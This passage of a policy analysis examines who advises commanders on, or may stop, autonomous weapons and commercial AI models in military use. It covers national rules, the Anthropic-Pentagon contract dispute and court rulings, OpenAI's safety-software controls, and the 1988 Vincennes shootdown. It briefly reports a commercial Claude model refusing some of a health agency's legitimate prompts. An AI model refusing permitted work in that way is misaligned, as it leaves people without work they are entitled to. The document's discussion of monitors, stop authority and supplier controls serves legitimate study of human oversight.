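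The two sides therefore disagree less about the adviser's role than about the legal force of some of her warnings. A commander may accept some risk that a gun will jam, but on the ICRC's reading, existing law already forbids him to launch a weapon once he learns that nobody can anticipate or limit its effects on civilians. A treaty would make the rule more explicit and give other states a common text to cite if he broke it. If the treaty also included the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people, an adviser who found that a weapon's target profile included people would be reporting a breach of the law, however accurate the weapon was.

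States could fill the gap by borrowing the wording of Article 82:

> States shall ensure that a person able to explain the weapon's behaviour and limits is available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level.

This hypothetical clause would suit either side's approach, because a government could adopt it as national policy without waiting for a treaty. It would not give the adviser stop authority, and the phrase "at the appropriate level" means states would not have to assign an engineer to every platoon. Objections would most likely concern trade secrets. Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the report should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, and an adviser who has seen none of these may not be able to explain much.

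## What national rules say about advisers and emergency stops

The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and NATO all have policies on military AI. These cover in detail who approves a system and who is accountable for it, but contain little about who advises the commander or who may stop a weapon in an emergency.

Directive 3000.09 is still the main American policy. The British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. Australia's are in its Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). NATO's standard, as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, is "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

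| | Who authorises use? | Who must know the limits? | Who may stop the system? | Who keeps the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Three senior officials approve most autonomous weapons before development and fielding. Permission to fire comes from the commander and the rules of engagement. | Operators learn them in training. Commanders must keep to tested uses. | Operators must have a way to deactivate the weapon. The directive leaves open who may order it. | The directive calls for monitoring after fielding. A Senate bill would add incident reports to Congress. |
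| **United Kingdom** | The level of approval rises with the risk, up to ministers. | Risk owners and operators | The rules on responsibility and reliability name nobody. | Senior leaders keep evidence of their decisions about ethical risk. |
| **Australia** | An "Accountable Officer" accepts the risks and may delegate authority through the chain of command. | Each Accountable Officer must tell the next. Users receive training that matches the risk. | The policy names nobody. | Accountable Officers document risks, limits, delegations and handovers. |
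| **NATO** | The quoted standard names nobody. | The quoted standard names nobody. | The quoted standard names nobody. | The quoted standard names nobody. |

Much of the table covers project approval, which may happen years before anyone uses the weapon in battle. An order about stopping a particular gun would more likely appear in a unit's standing orders or rules of engagement, which armed forces often keep secret. A ship or battery may therefore have such an order even if the public policies don't mention one. But because of these gaps, a commander who wants such an order has no national model to copy.

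### The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026, NSPM-11 gave the U.S. secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a yearly review after that. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so outsiders cannot tell what the revision changes. An unpublished version may exist, since the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

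CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Commanders would then need advisers who understand the targeting data as well as the weapon, because an error in a database could send a working missile to the wrong target. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes such a case from the early days of the war with Iran, when American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because their data were out of date.

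Congress may settle some of these questions first. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but according to NOTUS it does not specify what that judgment involves. The bill would also require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests. The reporting requirement would give units a stronger reason to preserve a weapon's logs after a malfunction, though it would not help anyone stop the weapon. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

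A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of a weapon that needs no operator once activated, unless launching the weapon counts as being in the loop. Deveraux uses the phrase in that broad sense, but it is too vague for an emergency because a person who was in the loop at launch may be unable to intervene ten minutes later.

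### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. Its latest edition is unclassified but not public, and is known mainly through a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It contrasts them with current "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates the action, and adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

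Attacks now need a commander's approval, but under the change they would go ahead unless somebody objected, as under command by negation. At present, an adviser's warning that a target recogniser is confusing lorries with rocket launchers can still reach the commander before he approves the attack. After the change, the warning might not reach him until the missile has been launched.

The power to stop a system therefore matters more under the arrangement the doctrine foresees. But Bloomberg does not report who would do the monitoring or whether that person could halt an attack without asking the commander. The doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

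The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise a commander to let software begin attacks today. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area and for following the law of war, whatever tools they use.

The American rules come closest to the view that the commander decides in advance. The directive allows a person to exercise judgment before activation and confines the weapon to limits that match the commander's intentions. The doctrine describes future machines that act first, under a commander who has already accepted responsibility. Neither document defines a role for the technical adviser in setting the weapon's limits for a mission.

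### New American organisations and careers

In a speech on 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. He wants to combine buying weapons with using them, so that "warfighters and engineers and entrepreneurs" can learn and adapt together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

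This could bring engineers much closer to the units that need their advice, but it could also make them less independent. An engineer whose project depends on rapid adoption has a reason to play down a fault. Before following an engineer's advice to keep a drone flying, a commander would want to know whether that engineer helped to sell it.

A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon hopes to establish by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that gave the team until 4 December to direct the military services on career fields for robotics. The Pentagon also plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly, and it includes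 no duty to advise commanders in the field about malfunctions.

The new command may have fewer powers than Hegseth wants. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) that the president can create it under existing law but may need Congress to grant the intended budget and purchasing authorities. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about support in Congress. The November memo addresses this possibility by noting that the secretary can delegate the authorities he already has.

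The new careers may affect advisers more than the command does. Hegseth said each military department was phasing in occupational specialties for autonomy, and the U.S. Army has a career field for AI officers. An AI officer on the staff would answer to the commander, whereas a contractor's engineer answers to a company. The commander could therefore delegate limited authority to order a stop to the officer and hold the officer accountable for using it.

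Belonging to a career field does not by itself give an officer that power, and general expertise does not replace knowledge of a particular weapon. An officer with a degree in machine learning may not know whether anyone has tested the unit's gun against a particular model of drone, so the unit still needs contact with the testers.

The Pentagon has struggled to staff a similar effort. Its office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts and told the Government Accountability Office that it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 steps in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said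 more collaboration could have eased problems they faced in that period.

The guidelines this office promotes are also weaker than a directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, told KJZZ that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the guidelines.

On 28 September, Hegseth signed a separate memo on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should consider the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo does not change the rules on using these defences in operations.

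The reasoning is partly sound, since a base without a working anti-drone gun is also in danger. But a reviewer who refuses approval must explain why, and ExecutiveGov mentions no matching duty for a commander who rejects a technical warning. A busy reviewer may find it easier to approve a doubtful system than to justify a refusal. Much will also depend on what counts as the same use. A tester might argue that moving a gun from a desert to a snowy valley is a material change, while the unit waiting for it might consider the use unchanged.

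### British limits and senior officers

JSP 936 covers everything from personnel software to weapons. Its central principle is that "context-appropriate human involvement" must give people meaningful control over an autonomous system. For every agreed use, the people responsible must state where humans are involved and who is accountable for the system. If the use changes, they must review the arrangement.

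This is more demanding than a general promise of human judgment, because someone must write down what people will do. A description of an anti-drone gun might have the operator watch the tracks, the watch officer approve automatic mode and the captain take responsibility for both. It would also need to cover what the operator is allowed to do if the gun tracks a friendly drone and the captain does not respond.

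The UK Ministry of Defence also requires the people in charge of a system to define its operating context and communicate it to those who need it, such as risk owners and operators. They must limit the system's behaviour, for example in space, time or function, so that they can estimate the risks better. The same reasoning underlies the argument for confining a drone to one crossroads for ten minutes. The British rules therefore come closest in method to the view that relies on limits, although they do not reflect its proponents' doubts about whether people can intervene.

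Britain has been less keen to turn such limits into international law. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that the government previously considered existing law sufficient, but has now joined the consensus on preparing a new instrument. Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister, told Parliament that people must be involved when forces use weapons that detect, select and engage targets. But in June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that some officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose the targets.

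JSP 936 requires senior leaders who oversee AI systems to review the ethical risks with "advice from suitably qualified and experienced personnel" and to keep evidence of their decisions. The level of approval depends on the risk that remains after safeguards, and AI that helps to deliver force gets special attention. These provisions give technical experts a recognised advisory role before a weapon enters service, but they do not provide the commander with an expert adviser when the weapon malfunctions.

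Responsible AI Senior Officers (RAISOs) work at a similar distance from the battlefield. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, each of its component organisations nominated one in response to JSP 936. Their tasks under JSP 936 include working with the person in charge of training so that it meets the organisation's needs. A good RAISO might therefore ensure that a gun's operators know its limits before they deploy. The post is a poor model for a duty engineer because one senior officer cannot watch every console in a large organisation.

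Three smaller provisions would help technical advisers more directly. The ministry tells its organisations to create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe discussing problems with a system. Where AI advises an operator, it recommends identifying other sources of information, as the frigate's crew did by keeping the drones' flight plan on a separate screen. If trade secrets or security keep people from seeing how a system works, it recommends finding other ways to understand it well enough. For example, an adviser could learn from extra tests when a recogniser fails, even if the manufacturer never shows her the code.

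In a cover note, the ministry describes much of JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. In *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), Iain Overton of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence objects that the ministry does not record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would have a file on why it accepted a weapon's risks but little evidence of whether those risks led to harm, and its advisers would have trouble learning whether their warnings had been right.

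### Australia's Accountable Officers

Australia puts the most emphasis on naming one responsible person. Its policy requires an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, to answer for each AI system's actions and outcomes during the current stage of its life cycle. The role passes to someone else when the system changes stage, for example from purchase to service. Each handover and any delegation of authority must be recorded in writing, and an officer who delegates authority remains accountable.

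The policy lists capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples of Accountable Officers. They mostly run equipment programmes, so the official who answers for an armed drone may not be the commander who launches it. Australian doctrine separately holds commanders accountable for what happens under their command. If a drone fails in a way that its designers knew about but the commander did not, investigators would have to work out how to apply both kinds of accountability.

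The handover rule is meant to prevent that situation. Before passing on responsibility, an Accountable Officer must document and accept the system's risks and limits and communicate them to the next officer. The outgoing officer must also explain the functions and limits of the "control model", which describes how users interact with the system and how people control it during operations. A control model might have a person approve each action or only supervise the system.

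A rule about emergency stops would fit well in a control model. For example, an Accountable Officer could let the operator pause a drone that leaves its area but allow only the commander to restart it. The policy does not require such a rule or provide for a technical adviser during operations. It calls for reviews after incidents, when an adviser's knowledge can help only future commanders.

Australia comes closest to the view that the commander alone decides, because it shares that view's main reason, that an identifiable person must answer for the result. But Australia lets an Accountable Officer delegate authority. Delegation must run through the chain of command, so stop authority would more naturally go to a uniformed engineer than to a contractor.

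The Cove argues that Australia has yet to choose an operational standard for its commanders, while its American partners use "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its British partners use "appropriate human oversight". The criticism is fair, because a policy covering a system's whole life gives a captain little help in deciding whether he understands a gun well enough to switch it to automatic. But adopting either phrase would help him only slightly, since "appropriate" doesn't define how well he must understand the gun. He would learn more from a short list of things to know before activation, such as the gun's tested limits, its present mode and the names of the people who may stop it.

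*The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, proposes something closer to a usable rule. Under its proposal, the government would build thresholds into decision-support software, at which the system would wait for human review before anyone acted on its recommendation. The software would stop itself, with approval given in advance. This would work best for measurable warning signs, such as a target record that nobody has updated for a year, and less well for a fault that makes the software assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

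Other critics think the Australian policy is too strict in requiring that people be able to trace how a system's inputs relate to its outputs. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* argues that electronic warfare systems that learn in the field cannot meet this standard. These systems adapt to enemy signals as they encounter them, so an adviser may be unable to explain a decision based on something the system learned an hour earlier.

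The objection is good, but it does not show that commanders can do without understanding their systems. Even if nobody can trace why a jammer chose a frequency, its crew can still bar it from the frequencies that friendly aircraft need and shut it down if it uses them. The adviser would then explain the jammer's limits to the commander, but not each choice it made within them. That would be enough for safe use in many cases, although the present wording on traceability may not allow this approach.

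### NATO and mixed forces

NATO's standard is too general to match any of the four views. The Strategist says the alliance's principles include oversight requirements similar to the American senior review, but a review before a system enters service does not determine who may act during an incident. The standard has to be somewhat general because NATO's members have different weapons and laws. Semafor reports that some members are also debating whether to relax their ethical constraints.

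The gap matters most when several countries share a base. Suppose an Australian officer commands an airfield protected by an American anti-drone gun with an American crew. A British engineer on his staff sees the gun track two returning drones as hostile and tells the operator to make it wait for consent before firing. The American directive says the operator should have a clear procedure for deactivating the gun, but it does not require him to obey the engineer. The engineer's ministry wants staff to raise problems, but gives her no authority over an American crew. If the gun has an Australian Accountable Officer at all, that person may be in Canberra.

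The commander can settle the matter beforehand by ordering the operator to switch the gun to consent mode whenever the duty engineer asks, and by ordering that only the commander may switch it back. He would need the American contingent to agree to this before the first drone took off, since its crew still follow American rules of engagement.

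## Whether company engineers may limit or stop a system the military uses

Unlike military engineers, who answer to a government, the people who know most about a commercial AI model usually answer to the company that made it. American forces now use large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can analyse documents, draft plans and, when connected to other programs, act on their own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has supplied U.S. defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its chief executive's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. An error in a plan can send a weapon to the wrong place, even though software used in these ways is not itself a weapon.

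If a model the military uses starts reporting ships that do not exist, the staff of the company that made it may be best able to explain why. The company may also be able to change or withdraw the model. It can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or run software that checks requests while the model is in use. Of these three measures, only the software lets company staff intervene during an operation.

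### What Anthropic can do to a deployed model

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises unusually detailed evidence, from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, about a company's power to limit or stop a model the military uses. After Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a defence contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or read the Pentagon's prompts. The government version has a monitor that records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The model does not change after delivery, so to alter it Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own head of public-sector business, but the government did not rebut it.

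An Anthropic engineer could not stop a deployed model even if a commander asked her to. She would also be slow to notice a fault. Secrecy protects the Pentagon from its supplier, but it also means that even the supplier's best advisers cannot see what the model has done until somebody with access shows them.

Refusals built in by training take effect without anyone at the company acting. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A headquarters under attack could not wait for a fix as a health agency can, so it would need another way to do the work.

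### The contract dispute

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans had applied to the Pentagon's work from the start, including in July 2025, when it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

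Amodei's main reason for the first ban was technical. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve their reliability. The surveillance ban rested more on values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei feared that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

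Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but he called access for "all lawful purposes" a "simple, common-sense request", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The two sides may have meant different things by "autonomous", as Fortune (2026) suggested. Amodei described weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely". A frigate's automatic gun that a sailor is watching is autonomous under Directive 3000.09 but perhaps not under Amodei's definition.

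Anthropic and the Pentagon also disagreed about who would settle doubtful cases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the Pentagon's last compromise came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. In his view, this gave Anthropic "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

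If Michael's account is right, the telephone call is the weakest part of Anthropic's position. A captain with seconds to respond cannot wait for an executive to answer, and the executive would know less than the captain about the attack. The parties could have avoided the problem by listing the exceptions in the contract.

### The designation and the courts

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave them until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If they refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory because they implied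 that Claude was both dangerous and essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others a six-month transition. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

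The designation rested on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The law at issue in the California court covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that this law was aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had changed its account of the danger during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

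The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling 2–1 under a law that also covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that the company "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful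 restrictions officials disliked.

The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because the law in that case is narrower. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because of the contract dispute.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, but the appeals ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about "hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November,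 Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018.

National Law Review warns that the majority's reasoning could reach ordinary commercial features, such as a developer's ability to push updates. The court did not decide that, but a cautious company might now give up any ability to intervene in a military system, including one a commander would want it to have.

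The dispute could also affect what company staff are willing to say. In a brief to the California court, 38 people who work on AI argued that the government's actions would discourage "professional debate" among those who best understand the technology. An engineer who has watched a company lose its Pentagon business over its stated limits may hesitate to tell a commander that her own company's model is unreliable.

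### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports that the contract also refers to existing law on surveillance and military AI, including the Fourth Amendment.

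OpenAI relies more on technical controls than Anthropic did. It says it will provide its models only through the cloud, behind safety software that it runs itself and over which it keeps "full discretion". This software includes classifiers that check how people use a model, and OpenAI can update them. The company will not install models on "edge devices", such as a drone's onboard computer, where they might control autonomous weapons. Security-cleared OpenAI staff will stay "in the loop".

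OpenAI says these controls make its limits easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract. It also told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation. Amodei reportedly dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted in the California case.

OpenAI appears to have more technical power over a model in use than Anthropic had. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was a contract term that the company could not enforce technically. A company that runs and updates the safety software, as OpenAI appears to, could in principle make it stricter overnight. The Pentagon therefore punished the supplier that seems to have had less power to interrupt an operation, although that supplier was openly refusing certain uses.

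Keeping a model in the cloud is also an imperfect barrier to autonomous weapons, because a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a drone by radio as long as the link held. Cloud hosting would, however, make it harder to put the model in a drone that seeks targets on its own under heavy jamming, the kind a person would find hardest to stop.

"In the loop" could mean that the cleared staff answer questions from a help desk, watch for misuse or have the authority to block a request. Before relying on the model, a commander would need to know which of these applies and whether company staff are on duty around the clock.

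### NSPM-11 and a stop approved beforehand

NSPM-11, which the White House issued on 5 June 2026, requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade "or materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" any AI system that personnel rely on for their missions. Agencies can do this through contract clauses or other means.

The sentence is ambiguous. If "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies to all the verbs, a company may be allowed to disable a system if the government agrees. If it applies only to "materially modify", a company may be barred from disabling a system even with the government's approval. The word order slightly favours the narrower reading, because the phrase directly follows "modify". The purpose of the rule favours the broader one. The White House wants to protect troops from a supplier that acts against the government's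 wishes, and a company that stops a system at the government's request is not doing that.

The memorandum also calls for systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". It requires neither that these people be government employees nor that company staff have their own switch. An agency could satisfy both readings more safely by keeping the switch under government control and letting a company engineer trigger its use.

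Suppose an air-defence headquarters uses a commercial model to combine radar reports into one picture, and the maker has a cleared engineer on duty there. The commander could approve the following rule:

> If the model shows an aircraft that no radar has reported, or leaves out one that a radar has reported, the company's duty engineer may ask the watch officer to return to manual plotting. The watch officer must do so at once and tell the commander. The engineer may not change the model, its filters or anyone's access to it. The commander may suspend this rule at any time, and only the commander may put the model back into use.

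The engineer judges whether the model should be stopped, an officer stops it, and the commander can cancel the arrangement. A strict lawyer could still object that the engineer has the power to block the model, because the officer must do what she asks. Changing "must" to "may" would remove the objection but make stopping the model somewhat slower. "May" is probably enough when the officer can check the radar reports in a few seconds.

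A switch that let staff stop the system directly from the company's offices would be much harder to defend. Staff there could not see the battle, an enemy might break into the company's network, and the commander might not learn of the stop until the system shut down. The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds a legal risk, since good motives did not protect Anthropic. Written approval would still put the company in a better position than Anthropic, because the Pentagon could hardly complain about losing a function it had agreed to suspend.

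The White House also expects commanders to remain accountable. The accountability clause in its memorandum mainly covers civil liberties, including free speech and unlawful surveillance, but the memorandum stresses the chain of command throughout. A commander would be accountable for a stop rule as for any other delegation.

Under the memorandum, companies can lose their contracts if they have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, though agencies may grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) describes the termination order more broadly, as covering companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products". A single warning about a faulty model would not meet the memorandum's test, and an engineer who gives one on a commander's instructions would be doing what the government asked.

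### A veto in war and a right to decline

The government's best argument is that the democratic case for a single chain of command also applies to companies, because neither voters nor the president can dismiss their heads. If troops depend on a model, its maker's rules could affect an operation that the maker knows nothing about. In the statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objects to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander planning an attack has to know what the equipment will do.

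Even a company executive with good judgment would be making military decisions without a commander's information or responsibility. Judges have also been reluctant to take on that role. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it did not want to manage "how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

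Anthropic's best argument is that a maker who knows its product is unreliable for some purpose must be able to say so and refuse to supply it for that purpose. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". If a maker says nobody has shown that its model can reliably choose human targets, that is evidence about the system's limits, and a military that punishes suppliers for saying such things will receive less of this evidence.

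The two arguments conflict less than they appear to in the public dispute. The democratic argument is strongest against a company that could interrupt a system troops already rely on, while Anthropic's is strongest before anyone relies on the system, when the Pentagon can still choose another supplier. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and promised to help it move to another provider without disrupting operations. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

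A company that declines a use still has something like a veto if no other model is good enough. Technical knowledge supports some refusals better than others. Anthropic's engineers are well placed to judge whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer, but they have no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should allow. A company may refuse to take part in surveillance for moral reasons, as a citizen might, but it should say so rather than present the refusal as a technical finding. If it refuses because the model is unreliable, it should also state which test results would change its decision. Otherwise the Pentagon cannot tell whether the company is waiting for a better model or will never agree.

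### Executives in uniform

The Army has also tried to get company expertise by making technology executives officers. In June 2025 it commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

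Like the Army's career AI officers, a reserve officer on duty is subject to military orders and could hold limited authority to stop a system. But an executive who sets a company's strategy may know little about why one version of a model misreads radar reports. The air-defence headquarters would benefit more from a commission for the engineer who tests that model.

The main objection is a conflict of interest. Palantir and OpenAI sell to the Pentagon, and an officer who works for one of them or owns its shares could gain from his own advice. He might play down a fault in his company's product or exaggerate one in a rival's. The usual remedy is to exclude him from decisions that affect his employer, but that also prevents him from advising on the systems he knows best. He could give up the job and the shares, though few executives would do that for part-time service.

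The White House also wants a broader pool, and in NSPM-11 it orders officials to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who can help with national security problems. University researchers and former company engineers might have fewer conflicts of interest, but they would know less about the newest models. A commander could ask one of them for a second opinion when the maker's engineer insists that nothing is wrong.

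### Replaceable models

If the Pentagon could change models easily, a supplier's refusal would matter much less. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells defence and intelligence agencies to bring in advanced models from several companies. A company could then decline a use without leaving troops with no model, and a watch officer could act on an engineer's warning and still have a model to use.

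The Anthropic dispute showed that the Pentagon could not switch AI suppliers quickly in early 2026. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, yet he needed up to six months to replace Claude. Crews also have to learn how far they can trust the replacement. One model's good test results on radar reports are weak evidence of how another company's model will read them, and a crew used to one model's mistakes may miss the other's.

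Having several suppliers also protects the government more than it protects a company that honestly refuses a use. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. If every supplier has to accept the clause, the Pentagon can switch between companies, but no company can rule out a lawful use in its contract, even if it thinks its model would be unreliable for that use.

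A headquarters can switch between versions of a model without waiting for procurement reform. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, so a unit that receives a new version could keep the old one installed, if its contract allows, and return to it if the new one causes problems. The unit would have to run the same test cases through both versions beforehand, so that the watch officer knows what to expect from the old one.

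## Whether commanders can use technical warnings in time

A backup is useful only if somebody notices the fault and the watch officer hears about it. The first three views of who decides all depend on something similar, because a commander cannot act on advice that arrives late, an adviser will not stop a weapon she believes is working, and an operator who misses the condition that triggers an advance order will not carry it out. Official inquiries into two sets of mistaken shootings, and one officer's account of a false nuclear alarm, show how warnings get lost and how one got through.

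### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, with about 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the last seven minutes before the shootdown from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the operations room.

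The table compares the data in the ship's Aegis system with what people said. Distances are in nautical miles, and a transponder is the device an aircraft uses to answer radar queries.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What people reported or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | A new track 47 miles away, using a transponder mode common to civilian and military aircraft | An operator marks it "unknown, assumed enemy". |
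| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same mode | The identification supervisor reports a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters have used. |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns away. A crew member jumps up and says "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raises his hand to acknowledge this. |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire. An operator reports that the aircraft is descending. |
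| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | The captain's air-warfare adviser hears repeated reports of falling altitude. The captain decides to fire. |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | The captain turns the firing key. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. |

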